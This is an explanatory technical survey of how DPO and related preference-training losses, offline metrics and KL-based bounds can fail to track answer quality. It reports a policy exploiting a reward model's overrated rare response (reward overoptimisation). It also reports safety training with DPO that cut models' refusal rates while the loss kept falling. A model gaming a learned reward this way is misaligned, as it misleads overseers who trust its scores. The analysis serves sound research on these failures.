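Policies A and B both make y₁ three times as likely as y₂, so they score the same on every offline metric. Both also have a higher margin than the reference model, a lower loss, and an implicit reward accuracy of 1 instead of 0. Ranking accuracy is 1 in all three rows because a tie counts as correct. But A writes much better answers than the reference model, while B writes the worst response 96% of the time.

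Any other policy with the same 3:1 ratio would get these scores too. If m is the combined probability of y₁ and y₂, the policy's value is m(0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5), or 0.875m. The policy is worse than the reference model when m is below about 0.51, but no metric computed on the stored pair depends on m.

The label is correct and the judge is perfect, so neither explains the failure. Missing data is only part of the problem. A second stored pair, comparing y₁ with y₃, would reveal policy B's failure, but ranking accuracy would still be a poor measure of quality even if the dataset contained every pair. The policies (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) both order all three pairs correctly, yet their values are 0.575 and 0.98.

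### What a pairwise loss leaves free

Rafailov and colleagues generalise the problem with some linear algebra. List every possible prompt and response, and let the vector u hold the change in each one's log-likelihood since the reference model, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). Represent stored pair i by a vector qᵢ with +1 in the position of the preferred response, −1 in the position of the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. The product of qᵢ and u is then the difference between the two changes, and the loss is

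$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \sum_i g\big(\beta\, q_i^{\top} u\big)$$

where g is −log σ for DPO and a different function for IPO or SLiC. Now make the vectors qᵢ the rows of a matrix Q. If a vector v satisfies Qv = 0, adding it to u changes none of the margins and therefore leaves the loss as it was. Such vectors form the *null space* of Q. Moving along them does not change ranking accuracy either, because both likelihoods in each pair change by the same factor.

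In the example, Q has the single row (1, −1, 0). Going from policy A to policy B changes the three log-likelihoods by −3.00, −3.00 and +1.57, and Q times this vector is zero. Because probabilities must sum to one, the probability of y₃ must rise when those of y₁ and y₂ both fall.

Real datasets leave far more room for a model to change without affecting its scores on the stored pairs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and each stored pair removes at most one dimension from the null space. Dividing log-likelihoods by response length alters which changes leave the scores the same, but not the number of dimensions they span, since each pair still imposes only one constraint.

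Rafailov and colleagues' smallest example has three responses and two contradictory judgements, one preferring y₁ to y₂ and the other preferring y₂ to y₁. The contradiction gives the DPO loss a minimum at a finite margin; with only one of the judgements, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew. If the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, the loss is lowest for any policy that does the same. They list (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as examples. The margin is strictly undefined at (0, 0, 1) because it involves the logarithm of zero, but the claim holds as a limit. At (ε, ε, 1 − 2ε), y₁ and y₂ are equally likely however small ε becomes, so the loss stays at its minimum while almost all the probability moves to y₃, which nobody has judged.

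This is consistent with the derivation of DPO, even though the derivation starts from an objective with a penalty on KL(π‖π_ref). The penalty would distinguish the two policies, since policy B is 0.74 nats from the reference model and policy A only 0.20, but it is an average over responses sampled from the policy, and the DPO loss uses no such samples. The derivation replaces the penalty with an implicit reward for every response, and the stored pairs determine only some of the differences between those rewards. Policy B is exactly optimal under the penalised objective for a wrong reward function that agrees with all of the data and scores y₃ above y₁ by 0.32.

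In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already proved that if a developer fits a reward model to the stored pairs and then optimises the penalised objective perfectly, the resulting policy also minimises the DPO loss. They also showed that a policy can minimise the DPO loss without optimising that objective. In their counterexample, the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only stored pair prefers y₁ to y₂. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimises the DPO loss, again as a limit, but the penalty would rule it out because its divergence from the reference model is infinite. Real language models give every response some probability, so in practice the penalty would be large rather than infinite.

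Xu and colleagues also ran a test with eight prompts, eight responses and small neural networks. DPO raised the probability of one response that was missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. A separately trained reward model also overrated some missing responses, but reinforcement learning with the KL penalty kept their probabilities low. The penalty limits how far the policy can move towards unseen responses, but it does not make the reward model more accurate about them.

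Rafailov and colleagues found the same behaviour in a toy decision process that resembles writing one token at a time. At each step, a small recurrent network chose one of three actions, and each sequence of actions traced a path through a tree. The researchers first trained the network to imitate the preferred path, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC to a single stored preference between two paths. Under all three losses, both stored paths became less likely, and some paths absent from the data gained substantial probability.

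### Why training moves probability away from the preferred response

The null-space argument shows that the loss permits the model's answers to get worse, but training need not make them worse. Suppose each response in the first example had its own adjustable score. A gradient step would raise y₁'s score, lower y₂'s by the same amount and leave y₃'s unchanged. When the ratio of y₁ to y₂ reached 3:1, the three probabilities would be about (0.475, 0.158, 0.366) and the value would be 0.55, so the answers would improve.

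A language model uses the same weights to compute the probability of every response, so a training step that widens the gap between the two responses in a stored pair also changes the probabilities of other responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a similar effect in reward models. Because all comparisons share the same parameters, the best overall fit can put a pair in the wrong order even when every rater agreed on it.

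In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied a common side effect they named *likelihood displacement*, in which the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses falls even as training reduces the loss. They call it benign when the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones.

A simplified example shows how a catastrophic case can arise. Suppose each word has a number for how strongly it expresses agreement, with Never at −3, No at −2 and Yes at +2, and the model scores a word by multiplying this number by an internal value h. Training the model to prefer No to Never raises h, because that widens the gap between −2h and −3h. But when h rises by 1, the score of No falls by 2, Never falls by 3 and Yes rises by 2. The model therefore gets better at ranking No above Never while becoming more likely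 to answer Yes.

Real models represent words and contexts as vectors with hundreds or thousands of components. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-word responses, the log-likelihood of y⁺ falls faster the larger this quantity is:

$$\langle W_{y^+}, W_{y^-}\rangle + \sum_{z \neq y^+,\,y^-} \pi(z\mid x)\,\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle$$

W_z is the vector the model uses to score word z, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The first term is large when the preferred and rejected words have similar vectors. The second is large when the vectors of other likely words point in the direction of W_{y⁺} − W_{y⁻}. Those words gain the most probability. They need not resemble y⁺, because subtracting W_{y⁻} removes much of what y⁺ and y⁻ have in common.

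The group tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They first trained three models to give the preferred one-word answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt, repeating the experiment with ten different prompts. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer No to Never, the average probability of No dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and variants of Yes were among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer Sure to Yes, the probability of Sure fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and No and Never were among the words that gained. When the same model learned to prefer Yes to No, the probability of Yes fell further, from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went mostly to other spellings of yes. The size of the fall therefore doesn't show whether it did any harm.

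### When refusals lose probability

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two answers to each request from the model itself, labelled refusals as preferred over other answers, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The models already refused often, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the requests. In those cases, a reward model chose the preferred answer.

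Training was meant to make the models refuse more often, but they refused less often. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out requests. The starting models had written the stored answers themselves, so an initial mismatch between μ and π_ref cannot explain the result. The DPO loss improved during training, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed that the models were becoming less safe.

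For longer responses, the group's theory suggests a score that can identify the harmful pairs in advance. A model computes an internal vector, or hidden embedding, at each token. With H⁺ and H⁻ for the sums of these vectors over the preferred and rejected responses, the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) is

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y^+, y^-) = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

A high CHES score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. To test whether the score predicts displacement, the group trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the range of scores. On UltraFeedback, the higher a subset's scores, the more the log-likelihood of its preferred responses fell, while in the lowest-scoring subsets it rose. Word-for-word similarity between the two responses did not predict displacement.

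Keeping only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a loss term that rewards a high likelihood for the preferred response also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less. The theory simplifies training by treating the hidden embeddings as freely adjustable, and the experiments cover small models whose only training goal was to refuse. They are good evidence that displacement can reverse the intended effect of training, but not that it usually does. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general helpfulness, so displacement may often be benign in that setting.

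Other papers explain differently where the probability goes. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses a model that ignores word order. When the two responses are equally long, DPO moves probability towards sequences made up only of the tokens that most distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one. If "the cat sat" is preferred to "the dog sat", such a model ends up writing "cat cat cat". *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises work on a "squeezing effect", in which probability moves from almost all responses to the one that was already most likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports this pattern in Pythia-410M on Anthropic's chat data, where the preferred and rejected responses both lost probability as the gap between them widened. These accounts are compatible because a model's starting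 probabilities and its internal vectors can both affect which responses gain probability.

### Is a falling likelihood a bad sign?

Displacement is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero. But some decline is unavoidable if the model changes at all. Developers usually train the reference model on the preferred responses first, so the average log-ratio on those responses is roughly −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative whenever the two models differ.

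In the first example, the average log-likelihood of the reference model's responses falls by 0.19 nats under policy A, which is much better than the reference model, and by 1.36 nats under policy B. A model can therefore improve a lot while this likelihood falls moderately. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, win rates also rose at first while the preferred responses became less likely. Shi and colleagues suggest that a slightly lower likelihood helps by making a model's output more varied.

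This reply explains why the average falls, but not all displacement. It assumes the preferred responses are typical of the reference model, which is false for many public datasets. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in base models that had no such preliminary training. More importantly, KL divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved, not whether they have moved to better responses. This matters most where few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning, and notes that probability lost by one of the few correct answers is likely to go to a wrong one.

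One could also change the loss so that it no longer rewards lowering both likelihoods. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rethinking DPO* that driving the rejected response's probability, π(y⁻|x), to zero minimises the DPO loss whatever the preferred response's probability, as long as that isn't zero too. They therefore replace π(y⁻|x) in the loss with the mixture λπ(y⁻|x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y⁻|x), which cannot reach zero. They prove that if the new loss falls at every training step, the preferred response in a one-pair dataset keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability.

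With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, this loss is 0.65 for policy A, 0.693 for the reference model and 0.78 for policy B, so it correctly ranks B last. But it would still rank B last if y₃ were the best of the three responses, which would make B the best policy. Cho and colleagues' loss builds in the assumption that unseen responses are worse than the preferred one. That may be a sensible precaution in training, but an evaluator who relied on it would be assuming what the evaluation is meant to test.

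### A lower loss can leave the ranking wrong

The DPO loss can also fall a long way without correcting any rankings. Chen and colleagues' condition for a correct ranking, a loss of at most −log σ(βc), determines how far. Here c is the reference model's error on the pair, the number of nats by which it favours y⁻, and the condition follows from writing the reward margin as

$$\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi(y^-\mid x)} + c\right)$$

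The ranking is correct when the logarithm is at least zero, which requires a margin of at least βc. The loss falls as the margin rises.

With β = 0.1, the loss must fall from its starting value of 0.693 to 0.474 when c = 5, which is quite achievable, but to 0.0067 when c = 50. An error of 50 nats is only a quarter of a nat per token over 200 tokens. Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs to correct tended to be much longer than the easy ones.

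A pair also has less influence on training as its loss falls, because its weight in each update is proportional to σ(−m), where m is the reward margin. Suppose the loss on the pair with c = 50 has fallen to 0.01. The margin is then 4.6, and the model has made up 46 of the 50 nats, but it still assigns the rejected response about 55 times the probability of the preferred one. The pair now has only a fiftieth of its initial influence. This helps explain why so few rankings changed in Chen and colleagues' own training runs, although the loss fell steadily.

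A developer who concludes from a lower loss that a model's answers have improved is assuming that its rankings have improved and that better rankings mean better answers, and either assumption can be wrong.

### Does only a win rate count?

Zhang and Ranganath's two conditions, that a score should rise with the judge's preference and weight each case by its frequency, allow only scores of this form, where h is an increasing function:

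$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The proof starts from the frequency condition. If a policy behaves like π₁ part of the time and like π₂ otherwise, its score must be the average of theirs in the same proportions. The same holds for mixtures of prompts or opponents. Any policy is a mixture of simpler policies that always give the same response to a given prompt, so its score is an average of the scores of single comparisons. The preference condition then determines the score of each comparison. When h leaves the probability unchanged, the policy's score is its ordinary win rate.

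Ranking accuracy and the DPO loss both fail the frequency condition when computed on stored pairs. Fresh samples would fix this, but the DPO loss would still fail the preference condition.

A model can score better while its answers get worse because the DPO loss rewards accurate prediction of raters' votes rather than good answers. Suppose there are only two possible responses, 75% of raters prefer y₁ to y₂, the reference model writes each half the time, and β is 1. The loss is lowest when the policy also gives y₁ a probability of 0.75, since the implicit rewards then predict the split in raters' votes exactly. That policy has a loss of 0.56 on such pairs, compared with 0.69 for the reference model and 0.79 for a policy that writes y₁ 95% of the time. Yet the 95% policy beats the reference model 61% of the time, and the 75% policy only 56%. Drawing fresh pairs from each policy and the reference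 model doesn't change how the three rank by loss. This happens even though the data cover every response and the judge represents the raters perfectly.

Zhang and Ranganath's conditions are reasonable, but an evaluator need not accept them. The frequency condition excludes any measure that depends on several responses at once, such as the variety of a model's answers. Suppose a programming assistant makes ten attempts at each problem and keeps one that passes the tests. A model that solves every problem half the time would succeed on 99.9% of problems, while a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest would succeed on 50%, even though both average 50% on a single attempt. An evaluator can still satisfy the condition by treating the whole ten-attempt procedure as the policy, which seems right if that is what users receive.

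The preference condition allows different choices of h, which can rank the same models differently, so "only a win rate" does not identify a single measure. Suppose one model beats the opponent 60% of the time on every prompt, and another does so 95% of the time on half the prompts and 20% on the rest. The first has the higher win rate, 60% against 57.5%. But under Bradley-Terry, average reward corresponds to h(p) = log[p/(1 − p)], which gives extra weight to near-certain wins, so the second model has the higher average reward. When Bradley-Terry holds, the two measures agree on the best possible policy, but they can still disagree about the imperfect models that evaluators usually compare.

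Preference probabilities also carry little information about severity. If a judge always prefers the opponent's answer to both a slightly rude answer and a dangerous one, no choice of h can separate the two. Measuring that difference requires another kind of data, such as ratings of harm. None of these objections supports the offline metrics, though, because an evaluator who rejected both of Zhang and Ranganath's conditions would still want a score that distinguishes policy A from policy B.

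Zhang and Ranganath's experiments show that a good measure of quality need not be a good training objective. They trained Pythia 2.8B to maximise several versions of the win rate directly, on two chat datasets and with various penalties and judges. On Anthropic's data, win rates over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%, and training with a perfect judge did not consistently help. The final training loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of h, penalty or judge did, which suggests that many runs failed to optimise their objective. Zhang and Ranganath still see a use for DPO because it is easier to optimise, but they advise choosing its checkpoints by win rate instead of by loss.

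## How large can the error be for a given amount of drift?

Suppose an evaluator closes the first gap by replacing ranking accuracy with a judge's score g(x, y) for each response, on a scale from 0 to L. An older model μ wrote the scored responses, but the evaluator wants the average score of a newer model π on the same prompts. Even if the judge is perfect, reusing the old average introduces an error of E_π[g] − E_μ[g]. This error has a mathematical limit when the two models are close enough.

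### A ceiling from total variation

The total variation distance between two models is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, averaged over prompts:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\mu) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \big|\pi(y\mid x) - \mu(y\mid x)\big|$$

It is 0 for identical models and 1 for models that have no responses in common. One can think of it as the amount of probability that must move to turn μ into π. In the worst case, all of it leaves responses that score 0 and goes to responses that score L, or the other way round. The error therefore can't exceed

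$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[g]\big| \le L\cdot \mathrm{TV}(\pi,\mu)$$

In the earlier example, where the share of fabrications rises from 5% to 50%, the total variation distance is 0.45 if nothing else changes. All the scores lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so their range, 0.6, can replace L. The ceiling is then 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, which equals the error in the example.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* gives a ceiling twice as high, 2L·TV, which is needed when the loss can range from −L to L. If the loss is never negative, L·TV is enough. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) gives this tighter ceiling for changes in the prompts instead of the responses, and notes that no smaller ceiling holds in general.

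### From KL divergence to total variation

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so in practice one estimates the KL divergence from samples and converts it. Two standard inequalities do this:

$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}} \quad\text{(Pinsker)}, \qquad \mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}} \quad\text{(Bretagnolle-Huber)}$$

We can prove Pinsker's inequality by sorting all prompt-response pairs into two groups, those more probable under π than under μ and the rest. This grouping leaves the total variation distance unchanged and cannot increase the KL divergence. If the first group has probability p under π and q under μ, then p − q is the total variation distance, and a short calculation shows that the divergence is at least 2(p − q)².

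The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality follows from two bounds on the overlap between π and μ, defined as the sum of √(πμ) over all responses. Jensen's inequality shows that the overlap is at least e^(−KL/2), and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that its square is at most 1 − TV². Together, these bounds give TV² ≤ 1 − e^(−KL).

| KL divergence (nats) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle-Huber | Lower ceiling for a score from 0 to 1 |
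|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 2.24 | 0.99998 | 0.99998 |

Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter upper bound on total variation distance up to a KL divergence of about 1.6 nats. From 2 nats on it is useless, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points out, because total variation distance never exceeds 1. The Bretagnolle-Huber bound stays below 1 at any finite divergence, and *On f-Divergences* (2018) recommends it for its simple closed form. But at 10 nats it guarantees only that the two models share at least 0.002% of their probability, which is too little to help an evaluator.

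Total variation is symmetric and KL divergence is not, so an evaluator can use whichever of KL(π‖μ) and KL(μ‖π) is smaller. In the fabrication example these are 0.83 and 0.49 nats, which give ceilings on the error of 0.39 and 0.30. KL(μ‖π) is also easier to estimate, because it averages over responses from μ, which the evaluator already has, and so requires no sampling from the new model. It does require μ's log-probabilities for those responses, which are usually unavailable if the responses came from people or from a model behind a closed interface.

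### Small differences per token add up

The bounds apply to whole responses, and two models that look nearly identical at each token can be far apart over a whole response. Because log-likelihoods add up over tokens, the divergence splits into one term per token (the chain rule):

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\mu(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

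Here y_{<t} is the part of the response before token t. At 0.02 nats per token, the probability of any single next-token event differs by at most 0.10 between the two policies. Over 500 tokens the divergence is 10 nats, and the upper bound on the difference in probability for any event defined on the whole response is nearly 1.

A difference of this size can arise without any training. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared a small Qwen3 model with a copy of itself that used 8-bit numbers to run faster. The log-probabilities differed by about 0.02 nats per token and by 8.9 nats over long responses. At 8.9 nats the ceiling on total variation is 0.9999, so in principle the two copies could have produced almost entirely different responses. In practice the difference did little harm. With a simple correction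 at each token, a model trained on the 8-bit copy's responses reached 46.5% accuracy on a number puzzle, the same as a model trained on its own responses.

Preference training can move a model much further. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on the TL;DR summaries, with a limit of 53 tokens per summary. KL(π‖π_ref) was 45 nats for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and 69 nats for a 2.8-billion-parameter one, which is roughly one nat per token. Neither inequality rules out any change in quality at such distances.

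### How a reward model's error grows

Instead of reusing the old average, an evaluator could score the new model's responses with a reward model ĝ fitted to the old data. The responses now come from the right distribution, but ĝ may be less accurate on them than on the data it learned from. Let e(x, y) = ĝ(x, y) − g*(x, y) be its error relative to a trusted rater, and let ε be the root-mean-square error on responses from μ. With the importance weight w = π(y|x)/μ(y|x), one can rewrite the average error under π as an average under μ and apply Cauchy-Schwarz:

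$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\big| = \big|\mathbb{E}_\mu[w\,e]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^2]} = \varepsilon\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\|\mu)}$$

The chi-squared divergence χ²(π‖μ) is the average of (w − 1)² under μ. Drift can magnify the error measured on the old data by at most a factor of √(1 + χ²).

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove this bound as part of a larger one for RLHF. In their analysis, more prompts and more samples per prompt reduce the sampling error but not this term, which shrinks only with a more accurate reward model or data closer to π. They also show that the factor is at most the product of a factor for the change in prompts and one for the change in policy. The policy factor is a maximum over all prompts, so a single badly covered prompt can make this version of the bound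 useless.

Their setting allows data from a mixture of policies, so an evaluator can limit the factor by including labelled responses from the new model. If the new model wrote 10% of the labelled responses, no weight can exceed 10, because μ gives every response at least a tenth of its probability under π. The factor is then at most √10, or about 3.2, however much the policies that wrote the other 90% differ from π. This bound requires measuring ε on the whole mixture, including the new responses.

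It is hard to measure ε. Tang, Chen and He note that pairwise labels don't reveal it directly, and under Bradley-Terry they determine only differences between rewards. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, therefore prove a version of the bound for reward differences. It limits the error in the reward gap between a response from π and one from the reference model, given the corresponding error for two responses from the reference model.

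A reward model can have a low error on the data and still be unsafe to optimise. Suppose one bad response has a true quality of 0 and a probability of 0.01% under μ, and every other response has a quality of 0.9. A reward model scores the others correctly but gives the bad one a score of 1, so its root-mean-square error on the data is 0.01. A policy that maximises the reward will write the bad response every time, so its true quality is 0, but the reward model scores it 1. The weight of that response is 10,000 and the factor is 100, so the bound is 0.01 × 100 = 1, which equals the actual error.

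Fluri, Lang and colleagues study this mismatch in general in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). For a given data distribution, a low enough expected error guarantees that the optimised policy is nearly as good as the best one. But for any fixed error level, there are data distributions on which a reward model can have an error that low and still lead to a bad policy. They show that similar problems persist when training penalises distance from a reference policy. In the invented case, however, a KL penalty with β = 0.1 would prevent the failure, because the bad response's probability would rise only to about 0.03%. Whether the penalty helps therefore depends on the data and the reward.

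### A rough guide: the lognormal model

To get from KL divergence to the chi-squared factor, one has to assume something about how the weights are distributed. The log-weight of a response is a sum of many token-level terms, so a normal distribution is a natural first guess. Suppose log w is normal under μ with variance s². The weights must average 1, so the mean of log w is −s²/2. Under π it is +s²/2, which is the KL divergence, and the average of w² under μ is e^(s²). So in this lognormal model

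$$1+\chi^2(\pi\|\mu) = e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)}$$

and the error can grow by a factor of up to e^KL. The third column of the table applies this to a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1. The last column adds the assumption that the errors average zero on the data and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

| KL(π‖μ) (nats) | Factor √(1+χ²), lognormal | Ceiling on the average error, ε = 0.1 | Ceiling if the errors have light tails |
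|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2,200 | 0.45 |

The last column comes from an inequality in Mroueh (2024), *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. If a quantity has such light tails under the old distribution, with scale σ, its average can rise by at most σ√(2·KL). Pinsker's bound is the special case for a score with a fixed range. The two bounds in the table differ so much because the chi-squared bound allows for the worst case, in which the error on each response is proportional to its weight. Optimisation pushes the errors towards this case, since a policy trained on a reward model gives more weight to the responses that the reward model overrates.

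With real weights, the effective sample size can halve at a smaller divergence than the lognormal formula predicts. Li and colleagues tested the formula on single tokens during training on samples from an outdated copy of Qwen3-1.7B. The formula predicts that 1 + χ² reaches 2, halving the effective sample size, at a divergence of 0.35 nats per token. In their test, this happened at 0.15 nats because a few tokens had very large weights.

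The weights can also vary less than the lognormal model predicts. A common alternative to training is best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n responses and a reward model picks one. No response can then become more than n times as probable as before. Mroueh's formulas give upper bounds of log n − (n − 1)/n on the KL divergence and (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) on the chi-squared divergence. For n = 16 these bounds are 1.8 nats and 7.3, so the factor is at most 2.9. The lognormal model would give a factor of 6.3 at the same KL divergence.

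Jensen's inequality shows that √(1 + χ²) is at least e^(KL/2) for any distribution of the weights. For a score from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is uninformative once this factor reaches 10, which happens at 2.3 nats in the lognormal model and by 4.6 nats for any distribution. At the 45 nats that Song and colleagues measured, the factor would exceed five billion even if the reference model had written all the data.

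### Why KL divergence can miss rare responses

A given KL divergence sets a lower limit on χ² but no upper limit. KL(π‖μ) is the average logarithm of the weight over π's responses, while 1 + χ² is the average of the weight itself, so a rare response with a huge weight adds little to KL(π‖μ) but a lot to χ².

Suppose one kind of response has a probability of one in a million under μ and 1% under π, so its weight is 10,000, and every other response becomes about 1% less likely. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, for which the lognormal model gives a factor of 1.09, but the actual factor is about 10. A reward model that is perfect except for overrating these responses by 1 point has a root-mean-square error of 0.001 on the old data and an average error of 0.01 on the new responses.

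On a scale from 0 to 1, an average error of 0.01 is harmless for most purposes, and Pinsker's inequality guarantees that a small KL divergence can't shift the average of such a score by much. The average error can be larger for a reward model whose raw outputs have no upper limit. If it overrates the rare responses by 1,000 points, the average error is 10.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty does not always limit the error. If the reward model's errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward under the penalty while being no more useful than the base model. With light tails, relaxing the penalty leads to policies of arbitrarily high true utility. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, so the heavy-tailed case is a concern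 for future reward sources more than for those models.

### Coverage coefficients

Theorists of offline reinforcement learning call these limits on the weights *coverage coefficients*. They measure how well the data represent the responses a policy tends to produce, and lower values mean better coverage. The strictest is the largest weight, max π(y|x)/μ(y|x). A milder one is the average weight of π's own responses, which equals 1 + χ²(π‖μ). In the fabrication example, the largest weight is 0.50/0.05 = 10 and the average weight is 5.3.

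Song and colleagues use the largest weight to explain why DPO can fail where RLHF succeeds. They assume that μ is the reference model and define two conditions:

- *Global coverage* means that one constant limits the largest weight for every possible policy.
- *Local coverage* means that a constant limits it for every policy within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

They prove that DPO needs global coverage, even if its implicit reward is almost exactly right on the data. In their counterexample, the reference model never writes y₃, and the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ are both slightly too low. The probabilities of y₁ and y₂ then add up to less than 1, and the remainder goes to y₃. With β = 0.1, y₃ gets 9.5% of the probability if both rewards are 0.01 too low, and 63% if they are 0.1 too low. This result is stronger than Xu and colleagues' earlier counterexample, which relied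 on a large error in the learned reward.

Song and colleagues report an objective of minus infinity. As in Xu and colleagues' example, the infinite value comes entirely from the KL penalty, which would be large but finite for a real language model. Users might not notice any problem if y₃ were a decent response.

For RLHF, Song and colleagues prove that local coverage is enough, provided the reward model's outputs stay between −R′ and R′. The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model is then at most 2R′/β, and its shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to the reward model's error times the local coverage constant. The two methods do differ, but neither condition gives much reassurance in practice. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, local coverage must hold for every policy within 20 nats of the reference model, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the constant can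 grow exponentially with the permitted divergence. Global coverage, taken literally, is impractical for language models because it must hold even for a policy that puts all its probability on any one response. With the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, the constant would have to be at least 10⁴⁷⁰.

The paper's proposed method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it on fresh, unlabelled samples from the current model. On TL;DR, it reduced the smaller model's divergence from 45 to 27 nats and raised its GPT-4 win rate from 42.2% to 46.4%. For the larger model, the divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats and the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. Penalising drift on the model's own responses therefore seems to help, although the bounds are still far from informative even at 27 nats.

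*The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses *coverage* in a related sense, for the probability that a pre-trained model gives to high-quality responses. It argues that this probability determines whether later training or best-of-n sampling can succeed. Cross-entropy loss, the usual offline measure of pre-training, can be a poor predictor of that success.

### Penalising the chi-squared divergence directly

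If the chi-squared divergence determines how far a reward model's accuracy carries over, training could penalise it as well as KL. Huang and colleagues do this with χPO, a one-line change to DPO that replaces log z in the loss with z + log z, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). With rewards between 0 and R, the best policy under the usual KL penalty can make a response up to about e^(R/β) times as probable as it was under π_ref. Under the new penalty, the limit is of the order of 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11 instead of 22,000.

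They illustrate the difference with four responses. In one version, the reference model writes y₀ 50% of the time, y₁ and y₂ 5% each, and y₃ the remaining 40%. Their qualities are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0, in that order, and the learner knows everything except which of y₁ and y₂ is the good one. Ten stored pairs have a 12% chance of containing neither, which leaves the learner to guess. If it guesses wrong and β is 0.1, DPO's policy writes y₂ 94% of the time and has an average quality of 0.03. The χPO policy writes y₂ 26% of the time and averages 0.36, still better than the reference model's 0.30. Both use the same wrong reward, but χPO moves less probability onto a response that the data hardly cover.

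Huang and colleagues prove that χPO only needs data that covers the policy one hopes to match, while guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy it might learn. Their result assumes Bradley-Terry preferences. They show that without this assumption, covering one good policy isn't enough for any method, no matter how many comparisons the dataset contains, because a policy's quality then depends on which other policies it is compared with, and the data may not cover those.

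They also tested χPO on TL;DR with Pythia-1B and GPT-4o as the judge. At β = 0.05, the win rates after one epoch were 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error. After four epochs, they were 48.0% and 38.0%. At β = 0.005, the win rates after one epoch were 50.6% for χPO and 14.7% for DPO, and DPO's fell to 0.5% after four epochs. χPO is less sensitive to long training and weak penalties. However, part of its advantage comes from drifting less than DPO at the same β, and the two methods performed about equally well at their best settings.

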